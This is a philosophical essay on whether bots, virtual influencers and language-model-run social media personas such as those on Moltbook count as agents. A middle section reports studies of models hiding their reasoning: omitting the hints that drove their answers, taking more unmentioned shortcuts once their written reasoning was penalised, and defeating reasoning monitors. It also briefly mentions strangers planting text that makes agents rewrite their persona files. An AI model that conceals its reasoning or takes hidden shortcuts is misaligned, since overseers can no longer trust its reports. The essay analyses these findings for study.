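# When do bots and AI-generated social media personas count as agents?

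## What are generated personas, and what does it mean to call one an agent?

A generated persona is a fictional character that a social media account presents as its owner. The character's pictures, words or decisions come wholly or partly from software. Marketing researchers call the most visible of these characters virtual influencers. Audrezet, Koles and colleagues, in *Virtual influencers*, define them as digital personas made with computer-generated imagery, AI or both that address the public in the first person and are typically managed by an agency, a brand, a single creator or an AI system. The definition covers characters with a staff of writers and characters with none, a difference that matters a good deal when asking whether the character, or anything behind it, acts.

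Bots are an older and wider class. A social media bot, for Ng and Carley (2025), in *The Dual Personas of Social Media Bots*, is an automated user that creates and distributes content and forms or dissolves connections with other users. Many bots have no character to speak of, only a name and a stream of weather warnings. (Ng and Carley use "persona" for a type of bot, such as an announcer or an amplifier. The word here has its more ordinary meaning of a character.)

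Both kinds of account have large audiences. *Instagram se llena de influencers creados con IA* (Qué!, 2026), a Spanish news report from October, describes a wave of AI-made Instagram influencers who all have the same bowl-cut fringe and have gathered millions of followers. *Cuáles son las 10 de creadoras de contenido hechas con IA* (Duran San Juan, 2026), published the same month, reports that Lu do Magalu, the face of a Brazilian retailer, had 9 million followers.

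Discussions of such accounts easily confuse four things. The account is the entry on the platform, with its login, followers and past posts. The persona is the character the account presents, including its name, look, history, opinions and manner. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up the account and can direct or stop it. The model, where there is one, is the trained language or image system that produces the content.

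### Five cases

The simplest case is a bot that posts on a fixed schedule. For example, a weather service might use a program to publish the local forecast at seven every morning. A person writes the template, and a clock triggers the program, which fills in the figures. The program needs no language model, and no one has to be present when it posts. Ng and Carley recommend this kind of bot to public health agencies.

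The second case is Lil Miquela, a computer-drawn singer and model. Trevor McFedries and Sara DeCou created her in 2016, according to Digiday's *Virtual influencers click with young audiences, yet brands' interest wanes* (2025). The character is a Brazilian American from Downey, California, who has released songs and fronted campaigns for Prada and Calvin Klein. For years outsiders had to guess how the Los Angeles company Brud made her posts. Robinson (2020), in *Towards an Ontology and Ethics of Virtual Influencers*, reported that some observers thought the pictures were wholly computer-generated, while others thought Brud photographed a human model and then distorted the head and limbs. Robinson thought a group of people at Brud probably wrote the text. He found no evidence of machine learning in the posts, even though Brud advertised itself as a specialist in robotics and artificial intelligence.

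Later reporting fits that guess. Dapper Labs, a maker of video games and digital collectibles, bought Brud in 2021. A few weeks later, its executives were talking about letting followers shape Miquela's story, according to dot.LA's *Dapper's Lil' Miquela Virtual Influencer Will Soon Be Controlled by Her Community*. But *They're famous. They're everywhere. And they're fake* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, describes a team at Dapper that creates the story lines, images and captions. Digiday also names Dapper as the owner, though Audrezet and colleagues, writing in the same year, still credit Brud. The reporting supports the view that people decide what Miquela says and when, though it doesn't rule out a caption writer asking a chatbot for ideas.

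Miquela seems fairly typical in this. SMARTmania's *Nepotřebují spánek ani platit hotel*, a Czech survey of ten virtual stars, found that people decide the characters' looks, opinions and stories, whatever tools produce the images. One of the ten, the digital model Shudu, was first made in an ordinary 3D program, and her movements later came from a living model. Exame's *Como perfis criados por IA já vendem produtos reais* (2026) reports that eleven people work on Aitana López, a Spanish virtual model, and that AI also produces text and interactions for some characters.

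The third case is an account whose posts a language model drafts and a person approves. The most similar accounts in the research literature are those that Ng and Carley call cyborgs, which mix human and automated posting and which public figures use to announce events or encourage vaccination. The person's contribution can vary widely, from rewriting every second draft to approving forty in a morning without changing them.

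In the fourth case, a language model runs the account from a persona file, a text loaded at each session that describes who the model should be and how it should behave. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) set up thirteen such accounts on Moltbook, a discussion forum built for AI agents. They used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to files, websites and messaging services. At the time, Moltbook had more than 200,000 agents that a human had verified.

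The fifth case is a personal assistant that acts through its user's accounts, sending the user's email or posting under the user's name. It can run on the same software as a model-run account. OpenClaw's default persona file is written for an assistant, with instructions to ask before acting externally when in doubt, to respect its access to someone's life, and to remember that it is not the user's voice. Yet nine of the thirteen Moltbook accounts ran on that default text unchanged. The two cases therefore differ less in the program than in whose account it uses and whom readers take to be speaking.

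### How a model-run account works

A language model takes in text and returns text, and it does nothing between requests. To run an account that posts day and night, the operator needs a second program that calls the model, and most of what looks like initiative in the account depends on that program.

A timer starts each run. Wilson and colleagues set theirs to go off every 20 minutes, which gave about 400 sessions per account in a week. Papers from early 2026 describe a checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, that the program read each time the timer started it. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, newer versions have replaced the file with an ordinary scheduled job. The job runs every 30 minutes by default, and the operator can edit or delete it.

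The program then gathers the text that the model will receive, drawing on files listed in OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*. SOUL.md contains the persona, tone and boundaries, and another file holds operating instructions. Daily logs record recent events, while an optional MEMORY.md keeps lasting facts and decisions for private sessions. The default SOUL.md opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." The model's only link to its earlier sessions is the text the program supplies, either from these files or from a saved transcript, which the program summarizes when it grows too long. *Autoreflection* (2026), a case study of OpenClaw agents, points out that the more of the model's limited space the files take up, the less remains for planning and carrying out tasks.

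The program then sends the assembled text to the company that hosts the model, and the model chooses an action by returning either a reply or a tool call. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that a tool call is structured text that names a tool and the settings to run it with. The model has no direct access to the website, so the program intercepts the call, carries it out and passes the result back to the model, which may then return another tool call.

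On Moltbook, Wilson and colleagues gave all thirteen accounts the same seven-step checklist:

1. Check notifications and answer comments.
2. Fetch the 25 newest posts and find three of interest.
3. Comment on them, solving a small arithmetic puzzle each time to get past the site's verification.
4. Upvote whatever is interesting.
5. Follow agents whose content has earned several upvotes.
6. Write a post "if inspired".
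7. Save the time of the visit.

The checklist requires comments in every session, but the model's output determines which three posts get them, what the comments say, and whether a new post appears.

Finally, the program saves the session, and anything the model has written to the memory files can be used again in a later session. If the model also has permission to edit SOUL.md, its character can change over time, which is why Wilson and colleagues withheld that permission. *Autoreflection* also notes the risk that strangers can plant text that steers an agent into rewriting its own persona file. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* documents the same division into persona and memory files in Hermes, a rival to OpenClaw.

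The persona is stored in one file and the model is chosen in a separate setting, so an operator can change either alone. Wilson and colleagues gave two accounts the same model but different personas. Oracle, which was instructed to speak rarely but with surety, averaged 9 words per post or comment, while Explainer averaged 261. When they kept the default persona and changed the model, the average rose from 96 words with GPT 5.4 to 216 with Claude Opus 4.7. Each configuration ran on only one account for one week, so the smaller differences in the study could be noise, but the gap between Oracle and Explainer is harder to attribute to chance. The operator can also change while the persona stays the same. Miquela's account and character both continued when Dapper took over Brud.

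### What exactly is generated?

"AI-generated" can refer to an account's pictures, its words, the decision to post, or the goal the posts serve, and the five cases differ on all four.

| Case | Pictures | Words | Decision to post | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled bot | None, or stock images | Operator's template plus data | Operator, in advance, through a clock | Operator's |
| Lil Miquela | Staff, with graphics software | Staff, as far as anyone has reported | Staff | Owner's |
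| Drafted and approved account | Either | Model, with human edits | Person who approves | Operator's |
| Model-run account | Model, if any | Model | Timer and checklist, then model | From the operator's and the platform's texts |
| Personal assistant | Rarely any | Model | User, or model within the user's permission | User's |

A persona's pictures attract most of the public attention, but they are the poorest guide to whether it is an agent. Miquela is the most visibly artificial of the five, yet people make every decision we know of for the account. The weather bot posts with no human present, though it may have no pictures.

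The goal is the hardest of the four to trace. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of behaviour on Moltbook, traced it through the files. An operator installs instructions that Moltbook supplies. Under these instructions, the program fetches another file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carries out its steps. That file includes the line "communities need participation to thrive". An account set up this way therefore gets its goal of participating from the platform, through an operator who may never have read the file. *Form Without Function* concludes that the program carries out whatever text is in the loop. Whether such a goal could ever become the system's own is a question about autonomy, and the answer depends on more than where the goal came from.

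### Four senses of "agent"

In its loosest sense, an agent is anything that has effects, including inanimate things such as bleaching agents. Audrezet and colleagues use the word this way when they call virtual influencers agents of transformation in marketing. All five cases are agents in this sense.

Engineers use the word more narrowly, for a program that takes in information and acts on it. Ng and Carley apply "AI agents" to social media bots in general, including those that fill in templates. The model-run account and the assistant are clearly agents in this sense, but Miquela is not, because no program takes in the comments and decides what happens next. The engineers' term describes how software connects to its surroundings and leaves open whether the software intends anything. Wilson and colleagues write of "autonomous AI agents" from their first sentence, but they then state that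 the behaviour they recorded reflects configuration and does not amount to intentional social acts.

For philosophers of action, an agent in the central sense is a being that does things intentionally, typically for a reason. Stamping on the stairs to annoy the neighbours is an intentional action, while falling down them is not, even if both make the same noise. According to the causal theory of action, which Robinson takes as standard, the difference is whether the person's own mental states caused the event. Robinson concluded that Miquela fails this test because she has no mind separate from her creators', and he classed her with cars and houses as a thing people use to exert their own agency.

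A morally responsible agent is open to praise or blame for what it does. This requires more than acting on purpose. A toddler may throw a cup on purpose, but few people would hold the child responsible in the way they would an adult. Robinson held the people at Brud responsible for Miquela's posts. He saw their secrecy about who wrote what as a practical difficulty that an outsider could solve by finding out who the writers were.

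Robinson's test for agency also requires that an influencer "act autonomously", which is a separate issue. A system has agency if it does things at all, autonomy to the extent that it directs itself in doing them, and consciousness if there is anything it is like to be that system. Whether a system has one does not settle whether it has the others. For example, a soldier under orders acts with little autonomy, and a person lying awake and still may be conscious while doing nothing.

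Robinson acknowledged that his verdict on virtual influencers might change once they created content without direct human input. Six years later, Wilson and colleagues' thirteen accounts did roughly that for a week, apart from occasional manual restarts.

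## What does the causal theory of action require of a persona?

Robinson stated his test for agency in a single sentence. The theory behind it is more detailed, and its best-known version comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, gathers the papers in which he worked it out from 1963 onwards. Put together, they count something a person does as intentional, under a given description, when four conditions hold:

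1. The person has a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain feature.
2. The person believes that this action, under that description, has the feature.
3. The attitude and the belief cause the action.
4. They cause it in the right way.

Someone who wants to light a room and believes that flipping this switch will light it meets the first two conditions. Davidson called such a desire a "pro attitude", a term that also covers moral principles, a sense of duty, and passing urges. It even covers a man's lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, which he never thinks worth acting on. Davidson later accepted that an intention is a mental state in its own right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, many causal theorists now place an intention between the belief-desire pair and the resulting movement.

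The third condition was the controversial one. Followers of Wittgenstein had argued that a reason explains an action by making sense of it, not by naming its cause. Davidson replied that a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason. The encyclopedia illustrates this with Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, which he believes Gus can supply. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but suppose he went only for the haircut. Something has to distinguish the reason he acted on from the one he merely had, and Davidson's answer was that only the first caused him to go.

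### One post under several descriptions

The words "under that description" matter a good deal for social media accounts. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counted this as one action with four descriptions, so the man did alert the prowler, though not intentionally. An event is a person's action if it is intentional under at least one description. A naval officer who torpedoes the *Bismarck*, thinking it is the *Tirpitz*, has sunk the *Bismarck*. If a wave throws him against the firing button, the ship still sinks, but sinking it is not his action.

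Suppose the owner of a garden shop invents a gardener called Rosa, writes a persona file for her, connects a language model to the account and leaves it running. Three days later the account tells a customer that foxgloves are safe around dogs, which they are not. The owner intentionally started the program and intentionally promoted the shop. The owner also meant replies to go out to customers, but had no particular customer or reply in mind. Misinforming a dog owner was unintentional. It was still the owner's doing on Davidson's account, because an agent's deeds extend to whatever the agent's actions cause. (Philosophers call this the accordion effect.)

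The effect has limits. Davidson listed asserting and lying among the things that a person can only do intentionally. So an owner who has never thought about foxgloves has published a false sentence about them without asserting it. Davidson suggests another limit in a footnote. If Jones intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford, and Smith does so intentionally, Jones has not shot Clifford, although we might say that Jones killed him. If the model's reply were its own intentional action, the owner would be in a position rather like Jones's, so how we may describe the owner's part depends partly on whether the model acts.

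Foreseen mistakes are harder to classify. Ferrero, in *Intention*, imagines an electrician who flips a switch to test a circuit, knowing that the room will light up but not caring whether it does. Ferrero asks whether lighting the room is unintentional in the way that alerting an unsuspected prowler would be, and points out that Davidson's early account does not settle the question. An owner who starts a program expecting one reply in fifty to be wrong resembles the electrician.

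It is easier to tell what people intend in the other cases. Whoever programs the weather bot intends to publish each day's forecast, but does not intend to publish "14 degrees" on a particular Tuesday. Miquela's staff choose her words, so they intend nearly everything a reader would care about. A person who reads and approves a draft intends to publish what it says, while someone who clicks through forty unread drafts intends only to publish whatever is in the queue. A user who tells an assistant to decline an invitation declines it intentionally, even if the model writes every word. If the model adds an excuse about a sick child, the user does not intend the excuse.

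### Robinson's argument about Miquela

All of these descriptions concern people. Robinson's question was whether the persona acts, and his argument has four steps:

1. An agent must be able to act autonomously, with its own mental states causing events.
2. Miquela has no mind separate from her creators.
3. So Miquela is not an agent.
4. So she is a tool.

Robinson includes autonomy in the standard account of agency, but the article cited for it, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, does not make autonomy a condition. According to *Agency*, the standard theory requires the right functional organisation, in which the being's desires, beliefs and intentions would cause the right events in the right way. The philosopher Alfred Mele, discussed in the entry, points out that the theory was never meant to explain autonomous action, which he regards as a more refined kind. Perhaps Robinson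 meant only that the mental states must belong to the agent. Requiring autonomy makes no difference to Miquela, who fails the test even without that requirement. It could make a large difference to a model-run account, which might act even while slavishly following its checklist.

The second premise seems right if the reporting on how people write Miquela's posts is accurate. Robinson thought that Miquela shows followers a kind of psychological continuity, since her opinions and personality change slowly, as a real influencer's do. But a team of writers can keep a soap opera character consistent for decades. Under the causal theory, agency depends on the states that produce the posts, and in Miquela's case those states belong to the staff.

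The last step needs another premise, because some things that aren't agents, such as rainbows, aren't tools either, and people often use agents, such as couriers. Miquela is a tool because her owners use her to sell things, which is a fact about them and would still be true if she had a mind. Robinson's conclusion about her may well be true, but it doesn't follow from her lack of agency alone. Nor would showing that people use a model-run account as a tool prove that nothing in it acts.

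Robinson left room for that possibility in a footnote mentioning Thomas Powers, who argued in 2013 that computer systems could be moral agents because they have intentional states that cause what they do, whether or not they are conscious. The theory can then be applied to Rosa's account, where no person chose the words.

### Could a model have the right states?

Rosa's lack of a body is less of an obstacle than it might seem. Davidson held that our most basic actions, the ones we don't do by doing something else, are bodily movements, but he used "movement" broadly enough to include deciding and computing. The closest equivalent for a model is the tool call that makes the program post a reply. The reply's appearance on the site and the customer's reading it are consequences of that call.

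It also matters little that a timer starts each session, as long as the right beliefs and desires then produce the post. An alarm clock can start a person's day without making the rest of it any less intentional. Beliefs and desires are lasting states, so something has to trigger them. Ferrero notes that for Davidson this trigger is the onset of an attitude, which is an event and can therefore cause an action.

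The persona file is the most obvious candidate for a desire, but on its own it looks more like an order. Suppose Rosa's file contains the line "You love helping people and you mention the shop when it fits." Such text has effects, as Wilson and colleagues found with the terse Oracle and the talkative Explainer, but a recipe also has effects on a cake, and a recipe is not a desire. If the owner gave the same file to a temporary worker who wrote Rosa's replies by hand, the file would be a set of instructions, and the relevant desire would be the worker's wish to do the job, or at least to get paid. Similarly, if there is a desire anywhere in the model's case, it is probably in whatever makes the model follow the file.

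Davidson's broad notion of a pro attitude includes duties and social conventions, as long as we can interpret them as the agent's own attitudes towards certain kinds of action. A trained tendency to carry out instructions might qualify as a pro attitude, but this condition assumes that the model has attitudes in the first place.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a system to have attitudes such as beliefs. Those who follow Daniel Dennett would attribute attitudes to a system whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. According to the encyclopedia's *Agency* entry, most defenders of the causal theory require the system to have internal states that represent the right things, and to be able to combine their contents in reasoning about what to do. The entry adds that it is far from obvious that artificial systems have such states. Davidson thought that only creatures with language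 could have them. That rules out dogs, but a language model appears to meet the condition. Meeting it doesn't show that the model has beliefs, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

A belief seems the easier of the two to find. The customer might mention a dog in her first message and ask about plants in her third. If some state inside the model carried the information about the dog from one message to the other and changed the advice appropriately, whether she asked about foxgloves, lilies or slug pellets, it would play much of the role of a belief. A note about the dog in the account's memory file could play part of the same role once the program had loaded it.

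A desire must also push towards a result by different means as circumstances change. Model-run accounts may show a little of this. If the site rejects a comment because the model got the arithmetic puzzle wrong, the model can solve it again and resubmit. On Moltbook, though, the checklist supplied the goal of commenting, and a habit of working through lists might explain the second attempt equally well. Kim Sterelny raised a similar worry about animals, according to the encyclopedia. He argued that a drive, a simpler mechanism that represents nothing, can sometimes explain behaviour we had attributed to a desire, and no one has ruled out that explanation for Rosa.

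The weather bot is a clearer case. It stores a number that represents the temperature, but it has no state that could combine with that number as a desire would, and it publishes the forecast because the clock reaches seven.

### Do a model's stated reasons move it?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but we can't simply read their beliefs and desires from it. Rosa's log might record that the customer is anxious, that a reassuring answer will keep her business, and that the reply should therefore recommend foxgloves. This looks like one of Davidson's pairs. But the log contains a reason that fits the reply, just as Larry's wish for cream soda fit his trip to the barber, and the third condition requires the reason that produced the reply.

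The evidence suggests that a model's stated reasoning often leaves out what caused its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. On average, the reasoning text referred to the hint in 25% of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

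Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the behaviour had greatly improved. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

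The written reasoning can still affect what the model does. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises Google's safety report as finding that Argon can often defeat attempts to monitor its reasoning, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. If hiding the reasoning makes the model perform worse, the text was presumably helping it reach its answers. It is unclear how much the text contributes in an easy task, such as a two-line reply about foxgloves.

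Something inside the model may still play the part of a reason, since something produced the unmentioned shortcuts in the Argon run and kept producing them after the model stopped writing about them. People's reports of their own reasons are unreliable too. The *Agency* entry describes a 1977 review, by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, of experiments in which people explained their behaviour by reasons that could not have been the real ones. The methods have drawn serious criticism. Even taken at face value, the review doesn't show that people act without reasons, and Nisbett and Wilson rejected that reading.

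With software, we can at least do a better test than asking. The *Action* entry gives an example from philosophers who think reasons are not causes. In it, Mary eats asparagus for her health if she would have eaten it without the good taste, but not without the health benefit. We can only guess what Mary would have done, but the shop owner can run the same session a hundred times with the line about mentioning the shop and a hundred times without it, then count the mentions. This would show whether the line makes a difference, but not whether it does so through anything that deserves to be called a desire.

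### Causing a post in the right way

Davidson's fourth condition exists because of cases like this one. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen and the man falls. His desire and belief caused exactly the movement they would justify, yet he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

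A similar case can arise with a persona. Suppose Rosa's file tells the model to embarrass a rival shop whenever it can, and a customer sends the account a private email that would do so. Suppose also that the model has states amounting to a desire to embarrass the rival and a belief that publishing the email would do it. The model starts to write a long analysis of how the email could be used, but the analysis exceeds the space allowed, and a bug in the program puts the end of it, including the email, into a public post. The post embarrasses the rival, and it happened because the model had that desire and belief. But the model never called the posting tool, and the leak is not its intentional action, just as the climber's fall is not an intentional action.

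Deviance can also come in after a real action. In an example that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired on purpose, but he doesn't seem to have killed the victim intentionally. Similarly, Rosa's owner might set the model to write gardening jokes in the hope of attracting attention, and the account might become famous because people laugh at one garbled reply. The owner would have wanted the fame and caused it, but not in the way planned.

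Davidson despaired of spelling out what "the right way" is, but the *Action* entry sets out several proposals by others. Mele suggested that an intention must be the immediate cause of the action. This excludes the climber's case if his nerves come between the thought and the movement. Other philosophers require the behaviour to be sensitive to circumstances. The climber's was not, because his hands would have opened the same way if the rope had been stickier. For cases like the pigs, a natural requirement is that events at least roughly follow the agent's plan.

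Harry Frankfurt drew a more radical lesson in 1978. He thought that behaviour is action because the agent guides it as it happens, not because of anything that happened beforehand. An agent can guide behaviour without doing anything. In Frankfurt's example, a driver coasts downhill, content with the car's speed and direction, and is in control because he could intervene if he wanted to. An owner who watches Rosa's replies appear, ready to stop them, is rather like that driver, but an owner who has gone to bed is not.

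The model-run account does fairly well by this standard, and certainly better than the bug. The model produces each word of a reply based on the words before it, and when a tool call fails, the program reports the failure so the model can correct it. By contrast, the weather bot in its simplest form would publish a forecast of 400 degrees if it received that figure. But Frankfurt required the guidance to be the agent's own. He did not count the adjustment of our pupils to light as something we do, because a mechanism in us does the adjusting. It is hard to say whether the model's corrections are more like steering or more like a pupil's adjustment without already knowing what the agent is. Philosophers have since extended Frankfurt's idea to habitual and automatic actions, but *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) argues that the versions proposed so far don't work.

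### Does the theory leave out the agent?

David Velleman argued in 1992 that the causal theory leaves out the agent, even as an account of people. A person can disown the desire that moves them, as someone might who snaps at a friend out of a resentment they don't recognise as theirs. The desire and belief cause the action, but the person hardly seems to take part. Velleman proposed that the desire to act in accordance with reasons could play the agent's role, because we cannot disown it.

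Mele answered that no desire could be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither. He also thought Velleman had misdescribed the problem. Someone who acts half-heartedly still takes part, though defectively, and the agent was never missing, since a human agent is simply a human being who acts.

That seems a good reply for human beings, but it works less well for Rosa. Mele can point to the person in whom the desires and beliefs occur, and everyone agrees that the person is there. With a model-run account, we might point to the model, to the program that calls it, or to the two together with their files, and these have different histories and different parts. We could explain how states cause posts and still not know which of these is posting. *Agency and Alienation*, a reply to Velleman, holds that we should start from the agent's place in the world she inhabits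 rather than look for an agent among the workings of a mind. That advice is harder to follow when it is unclear whether there is an agent to start from.

Another response to the missing agent is to make the agent itself the cause. On the agent-causal view, which Roderick Chisholm defended in 1964, a persisting thing with the power to bring about an action causes it, and this can't be reduced to one event causing another. Davidson thought the idea explained nothing. If the agent's causing of a basic action is a further event, we have to ask whether that event is an action too. If it isn't a further event, "she caused her action" adds nothing to "she acted". An older objection, also in the encyclopedia, is that a thing that persists unchanged can't explain why the action happened at one moment and not another.

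If Chisholm was right, Rosa is a poor candidate, since a fictional gardener has no powers outside her story. The model does persist from session to session, but as far as we know, it produces replies only through one event causing another, and nobody has given a reason to think it also has the special power. Alvarez and Hyman, in *agents and their actions*, deny that agents cause their actions and accept that there are inanimate agents. A posting program could presumably be one, like an acid that dissolves a stone, but this would not make its posts intentional.

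## Is it enough that a persona's behaviour makes sense as intentional?

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent that has them. That would make Rosa's account much easier to judge, because anyone could collect the evidence by reading its posts. We wouldn't need to start by looking for a belief or a desire inside Rosa's model, which is difficult.

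### When the intentional stance earns its keep

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its material make-up and the laws of nature, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has come across, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants.

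The obvious objection is that any object's behaviour can make sense as intentional. Dennett raised it himself, about the lectern in his lecture room. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that it will stay put, but we knew that already and picked the beliefs to fit. The intentional stance is useful only when it gives us predictions that we couldn't practically get another way. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) gives the example of a chess computer too complicated for even its designers to predict from the program. Its opponent can best predict its moves by asking what the most rational move would be.

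By this standard the weather bot is like an alarm clock, because saying that it wants to inform the public adds nothing to saying that it posts at seven. The model-run account is different. Its timer and checklist let us predict when it will comment, but not what it will say to a customer whose roses have black spot, and nobody could work that out from the billions of numbers that make up the model. A reader who supposes that Rosa wants to help and also wants to sell things can reasonably guess that the reply will suggest a treatment, probably one that the shop stocks. The reader won't guess the exact words, but Dennett conceded that we can't predict the exact words of a politician's speech either, only something less specific, such as which side the politician will take.

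Miquela is a more awkward case, because someone who treats her as a young musician with a taste for expensive clothes can predict many of her posts. But if Dapper lost a fashion contract, the posts about that brand would probably stop, and nothing in her character would explain why. Someone who treats Dapper's staff as the rational agents can make all the same predictions and also predict this change. Dennett's test is to choose the most predictive interpretation, so the beliefs and desires belong to the staff.

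Dennett came to make stronger claims for the intentional stance. In 1971 he wrote that his definition of intentional systems did not require them to really have beliefs, and that anyone who preferred to speak of "belief-analogues" would get the same predictions. By 1981 he was calling any system that the stance predicts well "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He held that we can choose whether to take the stance, but whether it works is an objective fact, so belief is not a matter of taste.

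### Quasi-beliefs and their critics

Many philosophers think that this is too generous. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that Dennett's approach attributes mental states to artificial systems that don't have them. The philosopher David Chalmers keeps Dennett's account of belief but drops the claim that a system that fits it really believes anything. On his definition, quoted by the blogger Benjamin Congdon, a system has a quasi-belief that something is so if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, and likewise for quasi-desires. In the abstract of his 2026 lecture *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers calls the systems we talk to "at least quasi-agents", leaving open whether they are more.

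Chalmers himself says that a system needs very little to have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. The terms let us say that Rosa's account quasi-believes the customer has a dog, and check whether it does, without first agreeing on what a mind is. They don't turn a reply into an intentional action. If the causal theory requires beliefs and desires, a reply caused by quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires is only a quasi-action.

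Congdon objects that a single instruction can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs. A model told to play a villain changes its apparent values at once, which looks more like a prediction about what suits the context than like a state of mind. The objection has some force if we are interpreting the model alone, since its quasi-desires are thin. But if we are interpreting the model together with Rosa's file, swapping the file changes the system, so it is hardly surprising that the quasi-desires change too. The objection would be stronger if Rosa's account wavered between selling plants and denouncing them while the file stayed the same.

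Realists about mental states think that having beliefs takes more than behaving as if one has them. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that held a conversation by looking up each reply in an impossibly large table of sensible conversations. Suppose a second Rosa account ran on such a table and published the same posts as the first. An observer who goes by behaviour alone has to treat the two accounts alike. A realist can say that the model behind the first account might have beliefs but that the table has none, because no state in the table carries the information about the dog from one reply to another.

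*AI Wellbeing* (2025) suggests that the realist's best candidate for a belief, in an agent built on a language model, is a declarative sentence in its written memory. This may make beliefs too easy to find. Dennett described a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. In a sense he possesses the information in it, but not in the sense that matters for predicting what he will do. Similarly, a note about the customer's dog doesn't help predict what the agent will do until the program loads it. Dennett also warned that beliefs people have put into words are a special case and may be a poor model for other beliefs.

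Others look at the model's internal workings. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act, and reach only a tentative verdict. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Chalmers wants researchers to read whole attitudes, such as wanting to win, from a system's internals, and not just concepts such as "bridge". But *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that such methods run into trouble even in central cases if researchers neglect behaviour. That seems only partly right to me, but it does seem right about desires. A state inside Rosa's model that became active whenever the shop came up would not be a desire to promote the shop unless it also tended to produce promotion.

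### What fluent language shows

Dennett was willing to attribute beliefs to clams. Davidson, whom *AI Wellbeing* also counts among those who tie belief to interpretation, was stricter and required language. He thought that having beliefs requires grasping the difference between what one believes and what is so, as a man does when he is surprised to find no coin in his pocket and realises that he believed something false. He also thought that a creature can get this grasp only by communicating with others about things they all respond to.

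A language model can produce sentences, which a dog can't, but it has much less contact with the world that dogs and people share. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who contrasts people, who learn language through embodied interaction with other speakers, with a model, which is "a disembodied computational entity". So fluency on its own is weak evidence that a model meets Davidson's condition. Rosa's account can produce "Sorry, I was wrong about foxgloves" in a second. It would be stronger evidence if the account then stopped recommending foxgloves to cat owners as well and went back to warn last week's customer. Even then, Davidson might have objected that the account has never encountered a foxglove, only messages about them.

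### "Why did you post that?"

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe proposed a test for intentional action that seems well suited to a persona that talks. *Why 'Why?'?* (2022) quotes her description of intentional actions as those "to which a certain sense of the question 'Why?' is given application". In this sense, "Why?" is a request for a reason for acting. "To annoy the neighbours" gives someone's reason for stamping on the stairs, whereas "pepper" gives the cause of a sneeze.

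Ferrero explains that the question "Why?" doesn't apply if the person was unaware of what they were doing, or knew of it only by noticing. Someone who learns from a friend's complaint that they have been humming can't say what they were humming for. Anscombe concluded that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without observing themselves. She also claimed, as Xu notes in a thesis on her work, that this knowledge is practical. She illustrated this with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match what is in the basket, the record is wrong, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in the shopping.

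Rosa's account will answer "Why did you post that?" whenever someone asks. But if a customer asks on Thursday about a post from Monday, the model can only read the saved post, and perhaps a note in the memory file, and compose an explanation. Like the detective, it has to infer the reason from the evidence. The owner could check this by adding a forged post to the record and asking about it. If the model explained the forgery as readily as the real posts, its answers would be evidence of its skill at explaining posts, but little evidence of why it wrote them.

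This doesn't show that Monday's post was unintentional. A person who has to consult an old diary to find out why they moved house still moved on purpose. Anscombe's test concerns what the agent knows while acting, and the account comes closer to passing that test. If the model writes that it will recommend lavender and then uses the posting tool to do so, the plan comes before the post and shapes it. If it posts "foxglove" instead, the mistake is in the post, as with the shopper's basket. But a model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its output, so a plan that matches the post isn't enough to count as knowledge of what the model is doing.

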